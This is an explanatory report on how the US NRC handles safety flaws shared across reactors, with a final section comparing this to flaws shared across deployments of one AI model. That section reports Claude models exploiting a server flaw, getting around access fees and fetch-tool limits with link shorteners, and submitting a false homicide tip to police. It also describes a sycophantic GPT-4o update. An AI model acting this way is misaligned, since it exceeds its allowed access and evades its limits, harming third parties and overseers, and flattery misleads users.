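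The task force did not examine the shutdown decision in detail because the Inspector General was already doing so. GAO did examine it and found that the decision-making process lacked credibility, but did not necessarily question the decision itself, given how little the NRC had known. GAO made five recommendations, and the NRC rejected two of them.

One recommendation was that the NRC write specific guidance on when to shut down a plant. The NRC replied that its existing rules covered the vast majority of cases, and that its most senior managers could decide the rare exceptions after consulting experts. But Davis-Besse was one of those exceptions, and the managers could not show afterwards how they had weighed the evidence. Guidance could at least have required them to record their reasons while the plant was still running.

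The NRC also refused to develop a method for assessing safety culture, meaning how far a company puts safety ahead of competing aims. It considered such assessments subjective and thought they would draw it into managing plants. GAO answered that it wanted the agency to watch for signs of decline, not to tell companies how to organise themselves. The NRC later moved some way towards GAO's position, and by 2014 it had identified weak safety culture as a root cause of the corrosion and changed its oversight to detect such weaknesses better.

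### An order for every pressurized-water reactor

The NRC moved faster with the other plants. On 18 March 2002, less than two weeks after the discovery, it issued Bulletin 2002-01, which asked PWR owners about the condition of their reactor vessel heads and their programmes for finding boric acid. In August, it asked in Bulletin 2002-02 whether they would supplement visual inspections with tests that can find cracks before they leak. Many owners gave no long-term plan and said only that they would follow guidance the industry was still writing.

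The engineering code behind the NRC's regulations required only a visual check for leaks, which inspectors could make without removing the insulation from the head. Revising the code and the regulations would take years, so on 11 February 2003 the NRC changed the licence of every PWR by issuing order EA-03-009 (*All Pressurized Water Reactor Licensees; Order Modifying Licenses (Effective Immediately)*, 2003). It justified the order as necessary for adequate protection of the public, so the order needed no cost test.

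The order ranks each head by its effective degradation years, or how long it would have had to run at 600°F to become equally susceptible to cracking:

effective years = years at full power × e^[45,330 × (1/1,059.67 − 1/T)]

T is the temperature of the head in degrees Rankine, which is degrees Fahrenheit plus 459.67. The constant 45,330 is the energy needed to start a crack divided by the universal gas constant. If the temperature has changed over the plant's life, the owner calculates each period separately and adds the results.

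At 605°F, T is 1,064.67 and each year at full power counts as 1.22 effective years. The NRC's figure of 19.2 effective years for Davis-Besse in March 2002 corresponds to about 15.7 years at full power at that temperature. At 580°F, the same 15.7 years would count as 6.9 effective years.

| Class | Effective years | Visual inspection of the bare head | Tests of nozzles for cracks |
|---|---|---|---|
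| High | More than 12, or any earlier cracking | Every refuelling | Every refuelling |
| Moderate | 8 to 12 | At least every second refuelling | At least every second refuelling |
| Low | Less than 8 | Every third refuelling or five years, whichever is sooner | Every fourth refuelling or seven years, whichever is sooner |
| Replaced | New head with less than 8 | As for Low | As for Low |

Plants in the Moderate class must do at least one of the two inspections at every refuelling. The NRC (2004) added the Replaced class when it revised the order a year later. Inspectors may test the nozzles with ultrasound, eddy currents or a dye that reveals surface cracks.

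The order also addressed the mistaken assumption about leaking flanges. If workers found boron deposits on a head, the owner had to check the affected metal before restarting the reactor, wherever the deposits came from.

In *Assessment of Exponent Report Project Number BN63097.001* (2007), NRC engineers Cullen and Collins tested the order against the consultants' theory of rapid corrosion. They calculated that Davis-Besse would have had 14.5 effective years in 1998 and 16.8 in 2000, placing it in the High class both times. They concluded that the required tests would have found the crack before the cavity formed.

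### What inspectors found

By May 2007, every High and Moderate plant had tested its nozzles for cracks within the previous two and a half years. Owners had repaired the cracked nozzles or replaced the heads. Of the 23 plants in the Low class, one had replaced its head and 19 had tested about 1,400 nozzles between them. Only one of those nozzles showed possible signs of this type of cracking.

These results support the ranking, which the NRC had already judged in 2005 to be effective for sorting plants into groups. Experience suggested that replacing a head cost less than testing all of it and exposed workers to less radiation. Owners therefore had a reason to replace heads that the order allowed them to keep. By 2007 every replacement head except the one at Davis-Besse had nozzles of the more resistant Alloy 690.

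The NRC added the inspections to its regulations in a revision of 10 CFR 50.55a published in September 2008, five and a half years after the order. According to a note on the NRC's copy of the revised order, the order stopped applying to each licensee that adopted the new provisions.

Davis-Besse had reopened in 2004 after a shutdown that cost FirstEnergy about $640 million. Its replacement head came from Midland, a cancelled plant in Michigan, and still had Alloy 600 nozzles. In 2007 Cullen and Collins estimated the head's age at about 4 effective years and did not expect it to crack, because it was still relatively young. FirstEnergy had nevertheless promised more inspections than the order required.

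During a refuelling shutdown that began on 28 February 2010, inspectors found signs of cracking in 24 nozzles. The head had small deposits of boric acid on it, but they had not weakened it. The NRC attributed the early cracking largely to a slightly higher temperature than expected, and thought that poor metal structure had probably contributed. The agency allowed the plant to restart after repairs but required another new head in 2011.

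The formula would not have predicted this. Even if the head had run at full power and 605°F from installation to shutdown, it would have accumulated only about 7.3 effective years, too few for the Moderate class. The formula accounts for time and temperature but not for differences in metal quality, so two heads with the same score can crack at very different ages. The order had only partly allowed for these differences, by moving a head to the High class once inspectors had found a crack.

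## What did Three Mile Island and Fukushima oblige US plants to change?

At Davis-Besse in 2002, workers found the hole in the vessel head before it caused an accident. The meltdowns at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011 led to much wider changes at American plants. Both times, the NRC started from what had gone wrong in the accident rather than waiting for weaknesses to go through its ranking of generic issues.

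### The morning of 28 March 1979

Three Mile Island 2 was running at 97 per cent power when the pumps feeding its steam generators stopped at about 4 a.m. Emergency pumps started, but workers had left two valves in the pumps' pipes shut, so no water reached the steam generators for eight minutes. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened and then stuck open, as one had at Davis-Besse in 1977.

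A light on the control panel went out when the valve received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean the valve had closed. They also trusted the rising water level in the pressurizer and cut back the emergency cooling. Later they turned off the main coolant pumps, which were shaking because steam had mixed with the water. The water then settled below the top of the core, and about half the fuel melted. The containment held, and some two million people nearby received an average of about a thousandth of a rem each, or 2,000 person-rem in total.

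### Nine bulletins and seven shutdowns

The NRC issued its first bulletin four days after the Three Mile Island accident and eight more by 26 July, according to its *Task II.K*. Among other things, owners had to teach operators not to judge the state of the plant by water level alone, and not to override emergency equipment unless leaving it on was unsafe.

Westinghouse had built a similar mistake into its plants' automatic controls. They started the emergency pumps only if pressure and water level in the pressurizer were both low, so a misleadingly high level could keep the pumps from starting. Owners changed the circuits so that low pressure alone would start them. A search for plants with the same relief valve would not have revealed this fault.

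Seven operating plants with Babcock & Wilcox reactors shut down under NRC orders, which set 21 requirements. Before restarting, owners had to make the emergency water supply to the steam generators more reliable and add circuits to shut the reactor down quickly if the normal supply failed. They also had to redo their analyses of small leaks and have every operator work through the Three Mile Island accident on a simulator. They finished some of this work in July 1979 and the leak analyses in September. Davis-Besse's owner also had to reassess the plant's own 1977 event, and did so in July 1979, 22 months later.

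Under the new instructions, emergency pumps could keep pushing cold water into a hot reactor, so one of the 21 requirements was for owners to show that the water would mix well enough not to shock the vessel. The NRC later extended this requirement to all pressurized-water reactors. Another requirement called for a failure analysis of the control system that had overcooled Rancho Seco in 1978. Any improvements that resulted did not prevent a second overcooling there in 1985.

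### The action plan

In May 1980 the NRC published a broader action plan, NUREG-0660. That October Darrell Eisenhut, who headed the licensing division, sent owners NUREG-0737, which listed the items the commissioners had approved, with schedules and clarifications of what each item required. The NRC asked owners to commit to dates and later made many of those commitments binding by order.

Several of the changes corrected specific failures at Three Mile Island. For example, owners had to install a relief valve indicator based on the valve's actual position, or on flow in the pipe beyond it, instead of on the signal sent to the valve.

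Plants also had to give operators a direct reading of the cooling margin, which is how far the water is below its boiling point at the current pressure. At 2,200 pounds per square inch, water boils at about 650°F, so water at 600°F has a margin of 50°F. If the pressure falls to 1,500 pounds per square inch, the boiling point falls to about 596°F and the same water starts to boil. The operators at Three Mile Island had gauges for pressure and temperature, but they had to work out the margin themselves during an emergency.

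Emergency procedures changed more fundamentally. The old ones told operators to identify the accident and then follow the instructions for it, which didn't work if they identified the wrong one. The new procedures are based on symptoms. Operators check a few essential conditions, such as whether the core is covered and whether heat can be removed from it, and restore any that are failing without waiting to learn the cause. Owners' groups wrote common guidelines for each make of reactor, and each plant adapted them. The NRC's *Task I.C* also lists procedures for verifying that staff performed operating tasks correctly, which might have caught the two closed valves.

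Owners also had to review their control rooms for poor layout. At Three Mile Island, more than 100 alarms sounded in the first minutes, and the gauge for the tank that collected steam from the open relief valve was behind the main panel. The NRC's *Task I.D* covers these reviews and a new display that shows the most important readings in one place.

### Too much at once

The industry objected to the volume of work from the start. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, commented on a draft of the plan, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) replied point by point and recorded the changes it made as a result. In 1981 a group of senior NRC managers visited utilities and concluded that the pace and nature of the agency's demands had created a potential safety problem. Each new requirement took time from engineers and operators who also had to run the plant. The managers' conclusion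 deserves more weight than the trade association's complaint because it reflected badly on their own agency.

The NRC responded by having a committee review new requirements. In January 1983 it also published a supplement to NUREG-0737 that covered the new displays, the control-room reviews, the upgraded procedures and other emergency preparations. The NRC now let each owner propose a schedule that dealt with these tasks together, instead of setting the same deadlines for all plants.

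The displays still took a long time. In April 1989, ten years after the accident, the NRC used its power under 10 CFR 50.54(f) to ask owners to certify that their displays met the requirements. But the most urgent changes at the Babcock & Wilcox plants took less than six months. Many of these changes involved procedures and training, and owners had a strong reason to hurry because their plants had to stay shut until the work was done.

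### One wave, several reactors

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off Japan caused 11 reactors to shut down automatically, including the three running at Fukushima Dai-ichi. The NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019) estimates that the tsunami that followed exceeded 14 metres at the plant. The owner had planned for about 6 metres. The water disabled most of the plant's power supplies, three cores melted, and hydrogen explosions wrecked three reactor buildings.

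Each reactor at Fukushima had back-up generators, but a single tsunami could reach nearly all of them. Neighbouring reactors also couldn't help each other, because most had lost power too.

The loss of all alternating-current power, called station blackout, had been an unresolved safety issue in the United States. The NRC closed it in 1988 with a rule that required each plant to cope with a blackout for a limited time, typically four or eight hours, on the assumption that someone would restore the grid or a generator by then. At Fukushima, reconnecting the damaged reactors to the grid took more than a week.

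On 12 July 2011, an NRC task force reported that it had found no imminent risk at American plants, but it made 12 recommendations on matters such as longer blackouts, earthquakes and floods, containment vents, spent fuel and emergency staffing. It also wanted explicit requirements for "beyond-design-basis" events, which are accidents that designers judged too unlikely to plan for fully.

The NRC avoided the worst of the 1980 pile-up by sorting the recommendations into three tiers. The first held the most valuable measures that owners could begin without delay. The second needed more technical assessment or scarce skills, and the third needed longer study or depended on earlier work. On 12 March 2012 the agency issued three orders and a demand for information:

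| Measure | Plants | What owners had to do | Position under the backfit rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitigating strategies order | All | Cool the core and spent fuel and protect the containment indefinitely without installed alternating-current power | Necessary for adequate protection |
| Vent order | Boiling-water reactors with Mark I or Mark II containments | Provide a reliable way to release pressure from the containment | Necessary for adequate protection |
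| Spent fuel order | All | Install reliable gauges for the water level in the spent fuel pool | Commissioners waived the rule |
| 50.54(f) demand | All | Re-examine earthquake and flood hazards, inspect existing protection, and review staffing and communications | No backfit, since it required only information |

The spent fuel order came from a false alarm at Fukushima. During the accident, officials feared that the fourth reactor's spent fuel pool had boiled dry, and nobody could read its water level. The pool had kept its water, but the uncertainty distracted people from the damaged reactors.

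Many owners of Mark I plants had already installed vents after a 1989 generic letter, but without a binding common standard. In June 2013 the NRC replaced its 2012 order with a stricter one that required vents able to work after the core had melted. It justified this new requirement as a substantial safety gain worth the cost. Its staff had also wanted filters to trap radioactive material in the released gas, but the commissioners did not order them and in 2015 ended work on a rule that might have required them.

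### Portable pumps and generators

The mitigating strategies order set a goal and let owners choose the equipment. The industry's answer was a scheme called FLEX, which has three stages:

1. Operators first rely on batteries and on pumps driven by the reactor's own steam.
2. They then connect portable pumps, generators and hoses stored at the site. A plant generally keeps one more set than it has reactors, so that one can fail.
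3. Heavier equipment arrives from one of two shared centres, in Memphis and Phoenix, which aim to deliver it within 24 hours.

The centres are possible because owners agreed on standard connections. A generator stored in Memphis can serve dozens of plants, so no single owner has to buy a complete reserve. FLEX also works without anyone predicting the cause of the blackout. An operator can connect the same pump after an earthquake, a flood or an unforeseen fault, provided the pump has survived.

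The commissioners noted in the record of their 2019 decision that most post-Fukushima improvements were in place by the end of 2016, less than five years after the orders. Power Magazine's *NRC Greenlights Final Rule Governing Nuclear Plant Mitigation of Severe Events* reports that Maria Korsnick, the head of the Nuclear Energy Institute, put the cost of equipment added for events beyond the design basis at more than $4 billion. That averages roughly $60 million for each of about 65 sites.

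### Did adequate protection require it?

The NRC treated the mitigating strategies order as necessary for adequate protection, the law's minimum standard, so it did not have to apply a cost test. But the task force had found no imminent risk in July 2011, and if the plants were safe enough to run then, it is hard to see why they needed new equipment to meet that standard eight months later.

The NRC answers that the backfit rule lets it redefine adequate protection when it learns something new. A weakness may also be tolerable for a few years but not for decades, as with unresolved safety issues. The NRC's argument is a reasonable defence of the mitigating strategies order, since Fukushima had disproved the assumption behind the 1988 rule. It is harder to apply to the pool gauges, which the commissioners considered valuable but not necessary for adequate protection. They waived the backfit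 rule for the gauges without showing that the benefit justified the cost.

### The 3–2 vote of 2019

Orders bind only the licensees that receive them, so the NRC also wrote a general rule. It proposed the rule in November 2015, and the staff sent the commissioners a final draft in December 2016. The draft would have required licensees to protect their FLEX equipment against the earthquakes and floods found in the new hazard studies. It also set requirements for staffing, communications, training and drills.

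By 2015 the studies had led the NRC to tell 33 plants to carry out detailed seismic risk assessments, because their newly estimated earthquake hazard exceeded the one in their design. The Union of Concerned Scientists said that about two-thirds of plants faced flood hazards beyond their original design, and that the flood level from heavy rain at Palisades was more than 25 feet above the level in the original design. Rain could hardly stand 25 feet deep on an open lakeshore, so the group was probably comparing water levels on different parts of the site.

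On 24 January 2019 Chairman Kristine Svinicki and commissioners Annie Caputo and David Wright voted to remove these requirements. Jeff Baran and Stephen Burns dissented. The resulting rule, 10 CFR 50.155, extended the orders on mitigating strategies and pool gauges to future plants and took effect that September. The NRC put its cost at $110,000 per site, compared with about $1.7 million for the 2015 proposal. The lower figure excludes the FLEX equipment because the NRC counted only costs beyond those of obeying the existing orders.

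The majority applied the backfit rule to matters that guidance already covered, such as staffing and drills. It held that the orders were enough for adequate protection and that nothing learned since had changed this. The compliance exception did not apply either, which left the cost test. The majority found no evidence that writing these items into the rule would make plants substantially safer. It left the new earthquake and flood hazards to the 50.54(f) process, under which the NRC could still demand changes at any plant that needed them.

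Baran called the decision a "complete U-turn" in a letter to senators that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission released in May 2019. Baran wrote that the commissioners had repeatedly and unanimously found that adequate protection required safety standards based on the new hazards. Baran added that no public comment had questioned the need to protect the equipment, and argued that changes at individual plants were never meant to replace the rule. Burns objected that the Fukushima accident itself came from a failure to act on new knowledge about natural hazards.

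The two sides also disagreed about whether earlier votes were binding. Burns argued that the majority had dismissed a March 2015 decision on reassessing flood hazards. According to Exchange Monitor's *Divided NRC Approves Post-Fukushima Nuclear Safety Rule*, the majority replied that the NRC should not use such internal memoranda to create mandatory requirements. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Commissioners Disagree on Final Rulemaking in Response to Fukushima Accident* (2019), attributed the majority's objections to the staff's failure to consider the backfit rule properly. But if the commissioners had already called the new standards necessary for adequate protection, the staff had some reason to think a cost analysis was unnecessary.

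The dissenters had the better argument about the equipment, although the majority was right that hazards differ by site and that the NRC kept the power to act. Suppose a plant was designed for a flood of 10 feet, a new study predicts 15, and the portable pumps are stored at 12. A 15-foot flood would disable both the plant and the pumps meant to save it. The rule could have required every owner to protect such equipment against the higher flood, but it does not, so the NRC has to identify and justify the change plant by plant. Many owners may have moved or protected their equipment anyway.

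### New definitions in 2026

In July 2026, the NRC proposed a package of reactor rules that would define "design-basis event" and "beyond-design-basis event" in its regulations, Nuclear News reported. The NRC also drafted guidance with "determinate and data-backed thresholds" for sorting events into categories. Other draft guides take a graded approach to natural hazards, under which the NRC would require equipment to withstand rarer events if its failure would have worse consequences.

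Clear thresholds would make decisions more consistent, and a graded approach could direct money to the equipment that matters most. But both depend on estimates of how often extreme events happen, and those estimates are weakest for rare earthquakes and floods.

A second package followed in September. It would also grade earthquake design by risk, update how the NRC sets new requirements for existing plants, and change how applicants for new reactors address issues that affect operating reactors generally (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). gHale does not name the portable equipment rule or the Three Mile Island requirements among the main changes. The change for existing plants may matter more after the next accident, because it could affect how easily the NRC can demand improvements like those of 1979 and 2012.

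## How well does the process work, according to its auditors and critics?

The NRC tracked its post-Fukushima orders closely enough to report that plant owners had finished most of the work within five years. In 2005, when its independent internal auditor, the Office of the Inspector General, examined ordinary bulletins and generic letters, the NRC had been tracking them much less closely.

### The 2005 audit

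The NRC tracked each generic communication only from the first proposal until it went out. After that, each plant's project manager decided how to record the owner's reply, the staff's review of it and any inspection. Managers could choose among four databases whose contents partly overlapped. Their guidance listed what had to happen before they closed a communication but not where to record it, and the auditors warned that some managers might keep no record at all. The number of plants that have dealt with a bulletin is one of the most important things to know about a shared fault, but an executive who wanted it would have had to collect it from many sources.

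The auditors also found 65 security advisories that the NRC had sent outside the formal process between September 2001 and January 2005. There may have been more, because the security office kept no complete log. Of the 65, 25 only gave information. The other 40 asked for information or action, interpreted rules, or appeared to impose requirements. They did not go through the usual checks for unjustified backfits, and a representative of the Nuclear Energy Institute complained that the NRC was using many of them to set new requirements without the necessary review.

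Managers in the security office thought the formal process was too slow. That was a good reason for not using it in the weeks after the attacks of 11 September, but a poor one three years later. The office sent 18 regulatory issue summaries through the formal process in that period, some on similar matters, and did not record why it chose one route or the other.

The third finding was about whether generic communications worked. In March 2004, after the corrosion at Davis-Besse, the commissioners told the staff to find out. The staff had a list of 104 bulletins and generic letters and planned to check 6 to 10 of them at 8 to 10 sites. They could not agree on which were most important, so at 12 plants they checked one generic letter and one regulatory issue summary, a type of document not on the list. They then told the commissioners that generic communications were effective.

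An NRC statistician told the auditors that even the original plan was too small and biased to support a conclusion about the whole programme. Visiting 12 plants could show how owners had responded to those two documents, but adding more plants would not have shown how they had responded to the hundred others.

The staff generally agreed with the audit. They said their review had been a case study, not a statistical evaluation. That fairly describes the work, but not the conclusion they sent to the commissioners. They also said NRC lawyers had reviewed the security advisories since at least 2003. The auditors replied that some advisories had gone out without legal review, according to the staff themselves, and that one from June 2004 appeared to contain a requirement.

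### What happened to the recommendations

Three years later, the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Status of Recommendations* (2008) listed only one of the audit's four recommendations as closed. The auditors classed the other three as "resolved", meaning that the NRC had an acceptable plan but had not finished carrying it out. The main remedy was an internal directive that the NRC (2009) approved on 5 March.

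| Recommendation | Result |
|---|---|
| Bring security advisories into the formal programme | The directive includes them and requires legal review |
| Look into adding White House budget office control numbers to advisories | Closed by April 2008 |
| Track every communication until closure | A database for bulletins and generic letters only |
| Develop a way to measure effectiveness | Staff must review each bulletin and generic letter when they close it |

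The audit does not appear in the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Status of Open Audit Recommendations* (2010), so the auditors had presumably closed all four of the audit's recommendations by the end of January that year.

These improvements were limited. The auditors accepted that the database could leave out information notices because owners do not have to answer them. The NRC therefore still has no central record of how many plants looked for a fault after receiving a notice about it. The effectiveness review is also narrow. Staff ask whether the document explained the concern well, whether owners answered adequately and whether the answers gave the NRC enough information to make a decision, but they don't have to ask whether the fault later caused fewer failures.

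Auditors later found weaknesses in how the NRC handled the commitments that owners make in their replies to generic letters, and in how it reviewed backfits. *NRC Doesn't Know the Meaning of Commitment* (Lochbaum, 2011) reported an audit finding that the NRC neither defined "commitment" in its procedures nor trained its staff on the subject. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Committee to Review Generic Requirements* called for an agency-wide process for reviewing backfits, a recommendation that was still open in early 2012.

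### Decades of delay

In 1996, the Project on Government Oversight complained about poor follow-up. Using the NRC's records, the group counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that owners had not yet made, across at least 62 plants. Some came from issues that the NRC had "resolved" as early as 1978. Owners said they had made another 389 improvements, but the NRC had not verified them. The group also found that since 1984 the NRC had closed 33 of 62 high-priority generic issues without requiring anything, and concluded that listing an issue was a convenient way to stall and later dismiss it.

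The 33 closures are the weakest part of this case. An honest investigation will sometimes find that no change is needed, and the NRC itself had concluded from similar figures that it was ranking too many issues HIGH. The 76 missing improvements are harder to defend, because the NRC had already decided what plants should do. The 389 unverified improvements may all have been in place, but the Thermo-Lag episode had just shown that paperwork could badly misrepresent what was installed at a plant.

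Some of the delay was the industry's fault. The group quoted Ivan Selin, a former NRC chairman, as saying that the industry had denied the problem with valves driven by electric motors without investigating it, so the NRC had to spend much time and money proving that it existed.

Heavy load handling took even longer. A loaded cask of spent fuel weighs nearly 100 tons. If a crane drops one into a spent fuel pool, the cask can crush the fuel there or make a hole in the floor that drains the water. In November 1977 the NRC put this problem in its top category as task A-36. It closed the task in July 1980 with a report that recommended precautions but required none, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists.

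The NRC then sent two generic letters asking owners how they would respond to the recommendations. The simpler recommendations included routing loads away from important equipment, training crane operators better and inspecting cranes regularly. More expensive ones included cranes that would hold their load even if any single part failed. The NRC encouraged owners to adopt these measures but did not require it.

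In April 1999 the NRC reopened the question as issue 186. It published a survey of crane accidents and other operating experience from 1968 to 2002, then issued three regulatory issue summaries between 2005 and 2008, telling owners in each that they did not have to act or reply. It then closed the issue again, nearly 35 years after it had opened A-36.

The group called this two half-hearted attempts at one problem. The group is right that the NRC never made its advice a general requirement, as it eventually did for steam generator tubes. But owners may have adopted many of the precautions anyway, since a dropped cask would be very expensive for them too. To settle the question, someone would have to find out which plants had safer cranes and whether those plants dropped fewer loads.

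### Running a plant while an issue is open

These critics regard years of operation with a known weakness as a failure of regulation. The NRC's legal position is that an open issue alone is not a reason to shut a plant. The agency presumes that a plant has adequate protection if it complies with its licence and the rules. Those rules continue to apply while the NRC decides whether they should be stricter, unless it finds a danger that needs immediate action.

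The NRC still has to justify letting a plant run. In 1977 one of its appeal boards ruled in the River Bend case that an open generic issue did not bar a construction permit if there was a good explanation of why the project could go ahead. The explanation could be that the problem had already been solved for that plant, that a solution could reasonably be expected before the plant started up, or that the problem would not affect safety for several years and other safeguards would be available if it was still unsolved by then. A 1978 decision on North Anna applied similar reasoning to operating licences.

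The Project on Government Oversight saw the arrangement as a favour to the industry. It quoted an NRC spokesperson who said in 1984 that generic safety issues were "developed deliberately as an accommodation to the nuclear power industry". That statement supports what Nader and Abbotts suspected in 1978. However, the appeal board's rulings also forced the staff to explain themselves for each plant, which they would not have had to do if they had left the issues off the list.

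For plants already running, the main safeguard is now the check for immediate danger when someone proposes a new issue. In 2019 the NRC Office of the Inspector General found that the programme generally followed its own guidance, but that the initial screening, which includes this check, had missed its two-month target for three of six proposals. The slowest took 198 days. One proposal concerned whether storms and low water in the Great Lakes could cut off a plant's cooling water. Its memorandum on immediate danger was missing from the programme's website, though the staff may well have written one.

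The staff make this first judgement when they know least about the problem, and at plants with small sump strainers it stood for far too long. The staff also judge each issue separately. The NRC's goal for core damage frequency is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026). If five open issues at a plant each added 1 in 50,000, each might seem tolerable, but together they could add as much risk as the whole goal allows. A plant's risk model can account for the combined risk only if it includes all five faults.

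### What the safety record can show

The NRC's best defence is its safety record. No American power reactor has had a severe accident since Three Mile Island, and by the agency's own count, precursor events have become much rarer.

The absence of severe accidents is weaker evidence for the process than it seems. According to the Project on Government Oversight, an NRC commissioner in 1985 cited the agency's estimate of about a 50-50 chance of another severe accident within 20 years. Two 20-year periods have now passed without one. If the odds had stayed the same, there would be about a one in four chance of avoiding an accident in both periods by luck.

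American reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without core damage. If they had exactly met the goal of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, the chance of no core damage in that time would be about 64 per cent. If the true risk were five times higher, the chance would still be about 10 per cent. This longer record also makes a very high risk unlikely, but it can't show that plants meet the goal.

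Precursors are more common than accidents, so they reveal a trend sooner. But a fall in the count can't show how much the generic issues programme contributed. Over the same decades, owners improved training and maintenance, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations pressed weak performers to improve. Some troubled plants also closed, which improves the average even if no other plant changes.

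Evidence about a single fault is more useful. For example, the decline in pipe cracks at boiling-water reactors is good evidence that the combined effort by the NRC and the industry worked, although it does not show how much each contributed. A stronger test would compare plants that made a repair early with plants that made it late, and count only the failures the repair was meant to prevent. The NRC could have built such comparisons into the effectiveness reviews it introduced in 2009.

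### Fewer people in 2026

The generic issues programme was small even before the latest cuts. The 2019 auditors found that 24 people had recorded about 5,670 hours on it between January 2015 and July 2018, roughly the work of one full-time employee. The real figure was probably higher, because some staff charged their time to other accounts.

The NRC as a whole is shrinking. From October 2025 to June 2026 it hired 72 people and lost 357, a net loss of 285, or about 12 per cent of the full-time staff it expected to use that year. Most of the loss came in the first six months, when 289 people left and 17 joined. The decline slowed considerably from April to June, when 68 left and 55 joined. The agency also did not complete some of its planned reactor inspections for 2025 because of the government shutdown that began that October.

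President Trump had ordered the NRC to reduce its staff in Executive Order 14300, though the order allowed for growth in areas such as new reactor licensing. *The Inspector General's Assessment of the Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges* (2025) lists five challenges for fiscal 2026: "Reforming and Modernizing Nuclear Regulation while Ensuring Regulatory Integrity", restarting closed plants, information security and AI, advanced reactors, and finances. The Inspector General cautioned that a challenge does not necessarily indicate a problem, but wrote that the NRC must keep the capacity to regulate existing reactors while it takes on new designs.

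The NRC argues that reform will not weaken safety. It says its new rules for advanced reactors will make licensing faster and cheaper "while continuing to prioritize safety", and it defends the inspection cuts by citing how well plants now perform. A smaller agency could protect the public just as well if it dropped only work of little value, but to do that it needs people who know why the older requirements exist.

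A recent investigation by the NRC Office of the Inspector General gives some reason for concern. The NRC had approved a licence change that appeared to let certain plants test some valves for leaks every six years instead of every two. These valves keep high-pressure reactor water out of pipes built for much lower pressure. If they fail, the pipes can break outside the containment, and the emergency pumps cannot reuse the water that escapes.

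The investigators found no immediate safety problem and did not substantiate an allegation that the NRC had abandoned its core damage goal. But the agency had not adequately explained why it was departing from its decades-old positions, and had not questioned the lack of risk information in the application. It has since approved or begun reviewing similar changes at other plants, along with a broader industry request, so any mistake in the reasoning could also become a shared fault.

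## What would this process look like for a flaw shared by deployments of one AI model?

When many organisations use the same AI model, one flaw can affect all of them, much as one supplier's faulty valve can affect dozens of plants. Each use of the model in a product or organisation is a deployment. Many deployments use a hosted model, which runs on computers owned by its developer or a cloud company, so the developer can change it for every customer at once. Other developers release a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who downloads them can run a private copy.

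### A flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reported 500 million active users.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Together, the changes weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but none of the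 pre-release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update.

By Sunday 27 April, user feedback had made the problem clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Users had a partial fix two days after the full release and a complete one after about four days.

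### Three faults at once

Anthropic took much longer to find three faults that made its Claude models give worse answers in August and September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traced the faults to the software and settings that run the models rather than to the trained models themselves.

The first fault appeared on 5 August, when the system began sending some requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to servers configured for much longer texts. It affected about 0.8 per cent of that model's requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread work between servers increased the share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. The rate peaked at 0.18 per cent for customers who used Sonnet 4 through Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004 per cent for those who used it through Google's. As with cracked pipes, exposure to the fault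 depended on local conditions as well as on the shared part.

On 25 August a configuration error began putting stray Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers. Around the same time, new code exposed a bug in a compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for Google's chips. The bug sometimes removed the most likely next word from consideration.

Users complained from early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback. Its tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read. The company began investigating in late August and deployed a fix for the first fault on 4 September, 30 days after it appeared.

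Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a public log of the incident, marks it as resolved on 17 September, but according to the postmortem, the routing fix had still not reached all of Amazon's service. The NRC used "resolved" just as loosely for generic issues.

### Unintended actions on real websites

The third case involved the models' own behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes four kinds of action that Claude models took during tests or internal work. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world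 impact to be minimal.

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide through a sensitive Philadelphia police form, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic had told the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. That instruction and the live internet connection probably contributed as much to the false tip as any tendency in the model. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip.

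A transcript review that began in July found most of the October cases. Rijo (2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*) points out that Anthropic did not publish the number of incidents or the share of test runs in which they occurred. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can estimate how often the same models might do such things for customers.

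Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring reliably catches this behaviour. The suspension protects outside websites from Anthropic's tests, but it doesn't change Claude for customers who have connected it to the internet themselves.

### Who has to report a flaw?

American nuclear licensees must report many events that harm nobody. AI laws mostly set a higher threshold, as the table shows.

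| Law | Who reports | What triggers the duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of the most advanced models | A "critical safety incident", such as loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Such developers with annual revenue above $500 million | A critical safety incident | 72 hours |
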